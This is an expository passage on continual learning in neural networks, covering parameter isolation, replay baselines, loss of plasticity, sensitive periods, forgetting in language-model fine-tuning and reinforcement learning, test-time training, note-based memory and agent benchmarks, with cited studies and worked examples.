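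Other methods divide a network of fixed size among tasks. In *PackNet* (2018), Mallya and Lazebnik trained a network on one task, removed the weights that contributed least, froze the rest and trained the freed weights on the next task. They added three tasks to a network trained on ordinary photographs, and it did almost as well on each as a network trained for that task alone. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task* (2018), Serrà, Surís and colleagues had the network learn which units to use for each task. They reported 45 to 80 per cent less forgetting than with earlier methods. With both methods, the network eventually has no capacity left for new tasks.

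Frozen parts also can't improve when later experience would help them, and the system has to choose the right part for each input. *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* (2026) studies this choice in factory inspection, where cameras look for defects and new products keep arriving. There is little reason to retrain a detector that still works for its product, so its method keeps the old detectors, adds one for each new product, and selects among them without being told which product is in the picture. This worked with six families of detectors on two standard datasets. The study also found that a system can forget little and still detect defects poorly.

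### The case for simple methods

Critics have argued that much of the complexity in these methods adds little. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) supports this with a deliberately crude method. It stores a balanced sample of the incoming examples and ignores the rest, then trains a classifier from scratch on that sample whenever one is needed. It beat specialised methods in almost all the settings tested. Those methods could learn from every example in the stream, so if they lost to one that used only the stored sample, they can't have retained much from the rest.

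Comparisons of these methods may also ignore how much computation each one uses. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023), Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues let methods store past data but gave each the same limited amount of computation for training. A method that used half of it to calculate penalties or projections would have only half left for learning. In experiments that took more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time, no specialised method beat a simple baseline that drew stored examples at random.

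The obvious alternative is to retrain on all the tasks so far each time a new one is added. If all tasks are the same size and take the same number of passes, T tasks then take 1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2 units of training, compared with T for learning each task once. For 25 tasks, that is 325 units instead of 25. Replay that fills half of each batch with old examples would take about 49. *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025) compared several methods on nine benchmarks made from engineering data. On several of these benchmarks, replay did about as well as retraining and took nearly half as long.

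Results still depend on the sequence of tasks. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for finding defects in industrial products, found that performance varied with both the structure of the sequence and the type of detector. *Beyond Expert Replay* used one fixed order for each set of tasks in every repetition, so it can't show how much the order mattered. Calling two tasks similar can also be ambiguous. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, note that the similarity may refer to the underlying data, to the way a researcher divided the data, or to the learner, and that studies usually don't say which. A ranking of methods on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank in another setting.

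When designers can keep the old data, the critics seem to be right, and replay is the sensible place to start. Defenders of other methods reply that many organisations can't keep old data. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work on reconstruction, adds tests on machining data from the engineering company Bosch. It cites the volume of data, rules on its use and the limits of factory systems as obstacles. Volume isn't always a problem. The 270 weld records in *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (2026), with 252 measurements each, would fit in a small spreadsheet, but such data are proprietary, and a factory may not want them to leave the site. The study therefore arranges its options by how much a site is willing to disclose, rather than recommending one best setting.

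### Maintenance at Bosch

In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning in a setting where forgetting has practical consequences. Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to estimate when equipment will need attention, so that a factory can act before the equipment fails without stopping production too often. The data came from Bosch and covered 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations kept entering production while earlier ones continued, so a model had to learn the new ones and remain accurate on the old, an example of domain-incremental learning. The machines produce so much data that keeping all of it and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible.

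Feuerriegel combined continual learning methods with robust optimisation, a way of making decisions that hold up when the estimates behind them are somewhat wrong. The baselines included models that simply continued training on new data, methods for online learning and for adapting to new domains, and a separate model for each configuration. The continual learning methods predicted better, and cost-related indicators were more than 40 per cent lower.

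The separate models are the most informative comparison because they can't forget anything. If continual learning beat them, it must have done more than prevent forgetting. One likely reason is that training on older products helped with newer ones that had little data of their own. Robust optimisation may also account for part of the saving. The result supports the reply to the critics for factories like this one, but it doesn't show that continual learning would beat retraining on the full history if Bosch could store it. New configurations also arrived slowly, about every ten weeks on average, whereas a household robot might have something new to learn every day.

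## Why networks can lose the ability to learn

Replay and similar methods protect what a network has already learned, but a system that learns for years must also stay able to learn new things. After long training, a network may learn a new task more slowly, or less well, than it would from fresh random weights. This loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, and either can occur without the other. In the earlier made-up table of three tasks, the learner forgot much of the first task but learned the third about as well as it had learned the first, so it had lost almost no plasticity. Another network might still do all its old tasks perfectly but be unable to learn a new one.

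### Thousands of tasks in a row

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a network to tell apart two classes of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs drawn from 1,000 classes. For each pair, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others. They paired the classes at random, so later tasks were no harder on average. Each test covered only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not directly lower the score.

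The network got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler model that cannot learn its own features. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89 to 77 per cent. With a well-chosen step size, scores rose over the first few tasks before they fell, so the problem might not have shown up in a short experiment.

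A network can lose plasticity even when it keeps training on all its old data, so replay with unlimited memory doesn't guarantee that it stays able to learn. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise five classes of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100, using every class so far at each stage. They compared it each time with a network that started from random weights and trained on the same classes. The older network did better up to 40 classes because of its earlier training, but then fell behind. At 100 classes its accuracy was 5 per cent lower, although it had processed more than ten times as many images, counting repeats.

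The decline was most dramatic in a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints, which learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Every 2 million time steps, the researchers changed the friction between its feet and the floor, so it had to adjust its gait. With the standard algorithm, it walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its rewards rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The robot forgot a good way of walking and then couldn't learn it again. Experiments of this kind typically stop at 3 million steps, just before the collapse. A real robot running at 20 time steps a second would reach that point in about 42 hours.

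*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found a similar decline in agents that cycled through a series of Atari games.

### Silent units, large weights and fewer dimensions

An old network differs from a new one only in its weights, so something about a new network's small random weights must make learning easy. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on up to 800 of the rearranged-digit tasks described earlier and found three changes that accompanied the decline in the networks' ability to learn.

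Up to a quarter of the units stopped responding, meaning that they output zero for every input. In many networks, a unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the result is negative. Suppose a unit has one input between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.5 and a constant of −0.8. The result is never above −0.3, so the output is always zero. A small change in the weight or the constant makes no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero and training leaves the unit as it is.

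The weights also grew. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the step size must stay below 2/100, or the weights will overshoot by more with each step in the steep direction. Each step then covers less than 2 per cent of the remaining distance in the shallow direction.

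Finally, the units' outputs became more alike, so each layer used fewer dimensions. Effective rank measures this. If pₖ is the share of a layer's activity that lies along dimension k, then

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

Four dimensions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, the effective rank is about 1.2, even though the layer has as many units as before. A network in this state can handle the current task but has few distinct features to use for the next one.

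These changes don't fully explain the decline. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse while leaving all three measures about the same. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) constructed learning problems in which measures such as the size of the weights went with either better or worse plasticity. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that no earlier explanation held in every setting it tested. It proposed that networks lose plasticity as they lose directions in which the training loss is curved. More recently, *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, by Prakash, He and colleagues, reported that these directions vanish before a network fails to learn a new task, which leaves gradient descent largely ineffective.

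In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (October 2025), Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues address why further training doesn't repair the damage. They proved that gradient descent cannot escape from certain arrangements of the weights, such as those with dead or cloned units. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights produce the same output and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical throughout training, whatever the data, and do the work of one unit. To test this, Joudaki and colleagues duplicated the units of a trained network. Under ordinary training, the larger network could do no more than the original could. In simple networks, a single step with random noise 1 per cent as large as the gradient was enough to start separating the clones.

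They also argue that learning well pushes a network towards these traps. A network that compresses its images of cats into a few shared features will recognise new cats better, but will have fewer distinct features left for a later task. The proof describes perfect cloning, an extreme case that real networks only approach.

### Replacing the least useful units

Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps supplying the network with fresh random units. It gives each unit a usefulness score u, and updates it at every step:

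u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3 contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, while a dead unit contributes nothing. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Update all the weights by gradient descent, as usual.
2. Update every unit's score and age.
3. In each layer, count the units older than a set age, such as 1,000 steps. Multiply that number by a small replacement rate and add the result to a running total.
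4. When the total passes 1, replace the lowest-scoring of these older units and subtract 1 from the total. The replacement gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

With 512 units and a rate of 0.00001, this replaces one unit about every 200 steps. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's answers, and gradient descent can raise those weights if the unit proves useful. Its score also starts at zero, so without the age limit the algorithm would soon replace it.

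The main alternatives are weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, and Shrink and Perturb, which also adds random noise to the weights. Normalisation rescales the units' outputs to keep them in a moderate range. Developers can also start again from random weights for each task.

| Method | ImageNet pairs | Rearranged digits | Simulated ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Falls to about the linear level | Falls steadily | Collapses |
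| Weight decay | Still improving over 5,000 tasks | Falls less | Avoids collapse, but walks less well |
| Shrink and Perturb | Keeps its plasticity | Almost no decline | Little better than weight decay |
| Normalisation | – | Better at first, later worse than ordinary training | – |
| New random weights each time | Slightly less accurate and much slower | Stays at its first-task level | Would lose all it had learned |
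| Continual backpropagation | Best | No decline | Keeps improving, with slight weight decay |

Starting again with a fresh network gives up the benefit of earlier learning. On the 5,000th pair of ImageNet classes, continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the images, while a fresh network needed about 125. Weight decay showed no decline on the ImageNet pairs even though it adds no diversity. According to the study's abstract, only methods that keep adding diversity maintain plasticity indefinitely.

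Joudaki and colleagues are more favourable to normalisation, which helped to prevent dead and duplicate units in their experiments. However, they used sequences of only 40 tasks, and Dohare and colleagues found that an online form of normalisation reduced dead units at first but later lost this advantage. The network that fell behind on 100 classes used both normalisation and weight decay throughout.

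Continual backpropagation doesn't prevent forgetting, because its score reflects only recent data. If a unit matters for an old task but is inactive during the current one, its score drops below 1 per cent of its former value within 500 steps. It then becomes a candidate for replacement, just like a unit that was never useful. Dohare and colleagues suggest a score with a longer memory. This would make the method more like elastic weight consolidation, which keeps a record of which weights matter.

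### Whether large language models decline too

Most of these networks were small. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The models learned from 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in each of eight languages in turn, then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy so that Vietnamese would still be new to the model the next time.

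At first, the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, because the other languages helped. Eventually every model got worse at it. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, and the one with 83 million weights after the seventh. The number of language blocks before the decline, T, roughly followed

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

where P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by only about 77 per cent. For a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. It gives about 81 trillion tokens for 100 billion weights, but that is more than 300 times the size of the largest model tested, so it is little more than a guess.

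Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed together, so the decline didn't require abrupt changes of language. The largest of the three took longer to decline. This qualifies a finding in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) that the loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually. A household robot may benefit from a world that mostly changes slowly, but slow change doesn't guarantee that it will keep learning.

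Some evidence comes from a larger model, OLMo-1B, which has a billion weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of it from different points in its training and taught each to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3 per cent worse at this than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had been better before this extra training. It also did worse on general questions, but that is closer to forgetting, since they found that the longer a model had trained, the more a given change to its weights harmed its existing abilities. They saw no such decline in models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is consistent with the formula's prediction of a decline at about 9 trillion.

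Developers may be able to delay the problem by changing training settings. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that models trained with stronger weight decay in the main stage gained more from later training. Some of these models performed worse than others before the later training but better after it, so a developer who chooses the best model at the end of the main stage could end up with one that adapts poorly.

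### Sensitive periods in artificial networks

Networks can have sensitive periods too. In the blurred-image experiment described earlier, Achille and colleagues trained a network on pictures that had been shrunk from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged again, which removed the fine detail. They then trained it on sharp pictures for another 160 passes. If the blur had lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network ended with up to three times as many errors as one that had seen only sharp pictures. A shorter spell of blur did the most harm when it began around the 30th pass, and little or none when it came much later. Kittens' sensitivity to having one eye covered for 10 to 12 days shows a similar rise and fall with age.

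The kind of deprivation also mattered. Turning the pictures upside down had no lasting effect, and random noise did less harm than blur, since a network learns nothing about pictures from noise but learns from blur that they contain no fine detail. Animals raised in the dark are similarly less affected than animals raised in the light with one eye covered. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) imitated a lazy eye by giving a network two halves of each picture through separate pathways and blurring one half early on. The longer the blur lasted, the worse the network did in the end.

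Such periods can occur without dead units. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found them in networks whose units pass on the weighted sum of their inputs unchanged, and so can't get stuck at zero as described above.

### Where the analogy fails

Achille and colleagues wrote that no amount of further training could undo the damage. However, their main experiment reduced the step size by 3 per cent after every pass, so the longer the blur lasted, the smaller the steps the network took when it then learned from sharp pictures. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect, then restored the original step size when the blur ended, which almost closed the gap. Achille and colleagues had also found a sensitive period with a constant step size, but that step size was only a fiftieth of the starting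 value in their main experiment, and Pawlak found that larger steps gave better recovery. Doctors have no comparably simple way to restore a child's early plasticity. Even in networks, restoring the step size worked less well when the blur had affected only some classes of picture.

Blur is also a normal part of human development, since babies start with poor eyesight. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) suggests that robust recognition may require early blur followed by gradually sharper vision. If so, the harm comes from blur that lasts too long or ends at the wrong time.

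In language learning, networks show almost the opposite pattern to people. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on German or Finnish and then on English with models that learned both languages from the start. The models that learned English later generally did as well in it or slightly better, but they forgot almost all of their first language. People who start a second language late usually find it harder, and adults who emigrate rarely lose their first one. Longer training on the first language, up to about 29 billion tokens including repeats, didn't change these results. That was probably too little training to cause a general loss of plasticity, which appeared only after about 280 billion tokens in the 83-million-weight model that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues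 trained.

Constantinescu and colleagues produced a more human pattern by applying elastic weight consolidation after the models had learned their first language. The models then kept much of that language and learned English less well. A biological change that reduces plasticity at a certain age could have a similar effect in people, and the brain prunes many of its connections in late childhood and adolescence. But the experiment is only weak evidence for such a change, because people differ from these models in many other ways.

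## Continual learning in large pretrained models

A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before its developers try to teach it anything new, so it has more to forget than the small networks in most of the experiments above. Developers also have more ways to teach it. They can continue the original training on new text, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. They can also let some of its weights change while people use it, or leave the weights unchanged and save text for the model to read later.

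### Further pretraining

In continued pretraining, a model keeps learning to predict the next token, but on a new kind of text, such as court judgments. Developers usually protect its earlier abilities by replaying some of the original text. Hou and colleagues describe a recipe that raises the step size again and mixes in a small share of the original text. In models with 405 million and 10 billion weights, this kept the decline in performance on the original text close to negligible.

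It is hard to know in advance how much old text to replay. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let old and new passages compete for places in each batch. They first train a specialist copy of the model on the new text alone, then score each passage by how much worse the current model does than a reference:

score of a new passage = current loss − specialist's loss

score of an old passage = current loss − original model's loss

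At each step, the method scores twice as many passages as it can use and trains on the top half. Suppose the loss on a legal passage is 2.1 and the specialist's loss is 1.8, so the passage scores 0.3. The loss on an old chemistry passage has risen from 1.5 to 1.6, so it scores 0.1 and ranks below the legal passage. Once the loss on the legal passage falls to 1.85, its score is 0.05 and the chemistry passage ranks higher.

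In a test with a 12-billion-weight model and legal text, this method did better than using a fixed share of 10 per cent old text. The model learned the legal text equally well, but its loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and its scores on general tests fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. The method needs the extra specialist, extra computation for scoring, and the original training text, which outsiders seldom have. For the Qwen models, Thede and colleagues had to substitute another model's training text, and the advantage on general tests shrank.

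A model can also generate its own replay material. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, had a frozen copy of a 4-billion-weight model produce questions and answers for four old tasks, and mixed these into the model's training on a new task. Accuracy on four tests that the replay did not cover rose by 1.1 points with replay and fell by 4.3 points without it. The gain on the new task was about 28 points in both cases.

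Cho and colleagues also show that a model can forget while its average accuracy hardly changes. In one run, the model began to get 3.56 per cent of the old questions wrong and another 3.61 per cent right.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of answers that somebody else wrote. In on-policy learning, the model writes the answers itself and training adjusts their probabilities. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy. The model typically produces several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

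A task from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, helps to explain why this may disturb old behaviour less. A network sees a handwritten digit and may name any even digit if the picture is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose it sees a 4 and gives probabilities of 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.2 to "9". If the training examples always answer "8", supervised training pushes the probability of "8" towards 1. Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "8" equally, so the network only has to give up "9". In the ideal case it keeps the other two in proportion and ends at 0.75 and 0.25. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of each result from the old behaviour is

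D(new ‖ old) = Σ new × log(new / old)

This gives 1.61 for the supervised network and 0.22 for the other, although both now answer correctly every time.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in those scores. The divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, with a simple curve explaining 96 per cent of the variation in the digit experiment and 71 per cent in the language models.

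The digit experiment also showed that on-policy learning isn't essential for reducing forgetting. Supervised training on the correct answers calculated to be closest to the network's existing behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the answers of a network that had already been through reinforcement learning matched the results of reinforcement learning. Forgetting seems to depend on how far the target answers are from the old behaviour, and a model's own answers are an easy source of close ones.

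Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but often a developer has only examples from an expert. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get on-policy training from such examples by using the model as its own teacher:

1. The model answers a question without help. In this role it is the student.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, reads the question together with an expert's answer.
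3. For each token in the student's answer, the teacher calculates how likely it would have made each possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

On the tool-use task, a 7-billion-weight model chose the right tool 42 per cent of the time on its own and every time when given the expert's answer. The model given the answer served as the teacher, and it diverged less from its original behaviour (0.68) than a model fine-tuned on the same expert answers (1.26). The student therefore learns to imitate a teacher that chooses the right tool but still writes much as the student does.

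When the model learned three skills in turn, it kept each one while learning the next, whereas with supervised fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It answered 89 per cent of questions entirely correctly, compared with 80 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. For questions that relied on the new facts indirectly, the figures were 98 and 80 per cent.

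The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. A 3-billion-weight model did worse with this method than with supervised fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion weights did four and seven points better. Students sometimes copied the teacher's phrasing, beginning answers with phrases like "Based on the text" when there was no text. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the method trains the student to match the teacher fully, which favours plasticity. Its version makes the strength of that matching adjustable.

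### The evidence against

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier studies had used tasks too familiar to the models. A model may already have been trained on an old dataset, which would make the skill easier to retain. They therefore chose five datasets released between May and October 2025, on medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts, and trained a 4-billion-weight image-and-text model on them in sequence.

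| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a penalty on divergence | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO (reinforcement learning) | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| CPO (Luo and colleagues' method) | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

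Both standard versions of reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning did. The results are consistent with the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they refute the stronger claim that it prevents forgetting.

Luo and colleagues argue that the usual penalty measures divergence in the wrong place. It compares the old and new models on inputs from the current task, but forgetting depends on what they do with inputs from earlier tasks. If D is the average divergence per token on an old task, H the maximum length of an answer and B the range of possible rewards, then

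loss of reward on the old task ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token still allows a loss of 0.22. Divergence on the new task is a good substitute only if the old and new inputs are similar enough, which may be why it worked well in the single-task experiments of *RL's Razor*.

Measuring D directly would require old data. CPO avoids this by marking the weights that changed most during each task, on the assumption that they mattered most to it, and penalising later changes to them. It resembles elastic weight consolidation but needs no Fisher calculation. The choice of weights matters, since marking them at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.2 per cent.

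On-policy learning also brings back the old problem of training data that change as the model learns. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and used them for supervised training. Models forgot substantially more when trained on the answers in their original order than in shuffled order. Replaying earlier successes during reinforcement learning reduced the forgetting.

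Other critics think supervised fine-tuning has been tested unfairly. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills while preserving old ones if developers choose its settings for both purposes. Cho and colleagues found that, with a step size of 0.0000001, a model gained 12 points on a new task and still correctly answered 97 per cent of the questions it had previously got right on other tests. With a step size a hundred times larger, it lost 2 points on the new task and correctly answered only 33 per cent of those questions.

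This objection applies directly to the self-distillation experiments, because Shenfeld and colleagues chose each rival method's settings only by its score on the new task. It applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared methods across dozens of settings and on both new and earlier tasks.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a partial explanation that fits both sides. Even when every example is correct, supervised training also teaches the writer's style, and in a simple mathematical model, learning that style is enough to disturb old answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal structure but learned the new task more slowly.

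Developers can combine the two approaches. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps supervised training for new tasks but replays the model's own answers to old ones. On the hardest test, backward transfer improved from −13.9 to −2.3 points with a replay budget of 1 per cent, and to −0.7 with 10 per cent.

### Weights that change during use

In test-time training, some of a model's weights change as it reads. In Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, these weights belong to a small network M that serves as a memory. The rest of the model stays frozen. For each piece of input, the model does the following:

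1. It computes a key k, which is a label for looking something up, and a value v, which is the content to store.
2. It gives the key to the memory and measures the error, ‖M(k) − v‖². A large error means that the input was surprising.
3. It changes the memory's weights by a step of gradient descent on this error, so that the key will produce something closer to the value next time. It also shrinks the old weights slightly, which makes room for new content.
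4. To recall something, it computes a query and feeds it through the memory without changing any weights.

Suppose the memory is a single weight w that starts at zero and multiplies the key, where the key is 1 and the value is 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the step size is 0.5 and there is no shrinking, w moves to 1 the first time the pair appears and to 1.5 the second time. The steps get smaller as the pair becomes familiar. With shrinking, w would fade if the pair never came back, much as old counts did in the robot that sorted household objects. The full design also carries over part of each step into the next, so the memory keeps learning for a while after a surprise.

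Ordinary training teaches the model beforehand how to choose keys and values, and when to store or forget. Hope, a later design by the same researchers, has several blocks of weights that change at different rates. Fast blocks record recent input and slow blocks change only after long stretches of input, somewhat like the hippocampus and neocortex in the theory of complementary learning systems. In one test, models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from material they read during use. A standard model lost most of its ability to translate Manchu when it learned Kalamang, and adding slower blocks restored much of that ability.

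This counts as lifelong learning only if the changes to the weights persist. Some methods discard them after each input. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested one of these, In-place TTT, on a series of new tasks and found little or no lasting improvement. Keeping separate changes for each user would make a model much less efficient to run, because a company can otherwise serve thousands of users at once with one set of weights.

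### What stored text can replace

Saved text is easier to manage than changed weights. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) can keep a record of everything it has done, search a database of notes, or write down reusable skills as instructions. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares two methods that save text, GEPA and ACE, with several that change weights, mostly using the same 8-billion-weight model. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. ACE maintains a playbook of advice and edits it entry by entry.

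The results depended on what the model had to learn. In a sequence of three unrelated tasks, GEPA quickly improved by almost 40 per cent on financial questions, then lost nearly all of this gain while learning biology. GEPA had changed the model's instructions but not its weights, so rewriting instructions can cause something very like catastrophic forgetting. A form of self-distillation was the only method that ended at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

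Text did better with facts that had changed on Wikipedia. GEPA answered questions about these more accurately than any other method, although its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-distillation did more damage here, halving its score on unchanged facts from 0.30 to 0.15. However, the study had altered the method by using the model from the previous stage as the teacher and not showing it an expert's answer, so the result is weak evidence about the version that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed. Among the methods that changed weights, only GRPO learned some of the new facts without losing old ones.

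The stored text was least useful for predicting whether a company's share price would rise, based on its annual report. Each report contains only very weak evidence, so a learner has to combine evidence from many of them. GEPA produced general advice about financial analysis, and its predictions for later years got worse. Self-distillation reached about 62 per cent accuracy on later years, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

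Both approaches worked for procedures. One test used chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success from zero to 40 per cent. These figures don't show which approach is better, because the models and the lessons were different.

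Stored text can replace an update to a model's weights when someone can state the lesson in words and the model can already follow it. It is a poor substitute when the lesson consists of many subtle patterns, as in learning to recognise a face or to walk.

### Benchmarks of learning from experience

Most tests of AI agents use separate tasks, so a strong model can do well without learning from earlier ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) uses sequences in which earlier tasks contain information that helps with later ones. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher reward for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

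To separate learning from existing ability, they run every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for each task:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.55 with experience and 0.40 without, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25 per cent. Across six fields, including software, disease forecasting and poker, the results included these:

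| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record in its context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which compresses long records | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full record in its context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full record in its context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
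| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record works better than systems designed to manage memory. With GPT-5.4, the full record clearly beat the playbook and the notepad, but Mem0 had the same gain as the full record. The sequences also had at most tens of tasks in most fields, which favours keeping everything. An agent that worked for a year would eventually run out of room for the full record.

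Some agents held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Others adapted to new conditions but benefited little from what they had learned under earlier ones. No system made much progress in the epidemiology tasks, where misleading correlations hid the useful pattern. Newer models have since replaced all those tested and may do better.

The order of tasks affects what such a benchmark can show. In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues argue that many benchmarks string tasks together without checking whether one could help with another. They build coding, research and reasoning sequences in which later tasks combine parts of earlier ones, and find that these show differences between memory designs more clearly than ordinary sequences do. *ContinualSkillBench* links 100 tasks in each of five fields and finds that working through them in order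 generally helps, though the benefit varies widely across models and fields.

### Whether longer contexts and better notes are enough

Some researchers think that models will never need to change their weights during use. Contexts can now hold a million tokens or more, roughly the length of several long novels, and models learn well from that text. People can inspect, correct and delete the notes a model keeps, and a new model can use its predecessor's notes. Learning stored in weights doesn't transfer so easily. Jiang and colleagues describe companies that must either stay with an outdated model or repeat their specialised training every time they move to a new one.

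The experiment on natural disasters supports this view for facts. A model that could read the right article answered 91 per cent of the questions entirely correctly, slightly more than the 89 per cent from self-distillation. But Shenfeld and colleagues always gave it the right article. In ordinary use, a system has to find the relevant note among thousands, and only some of the old and new notes fit in the limited space.

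A stored note is hardest to find when the user's request doesn't mention its subject. If a user mentions a nut allergy in March and asks for a cake recipe in June, a search for notes about cakes may miss the allergy. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* tests whether LLMs can recall facts that are only implicitly relevant, combine new facts with old ones, and revise outdated beliefs.

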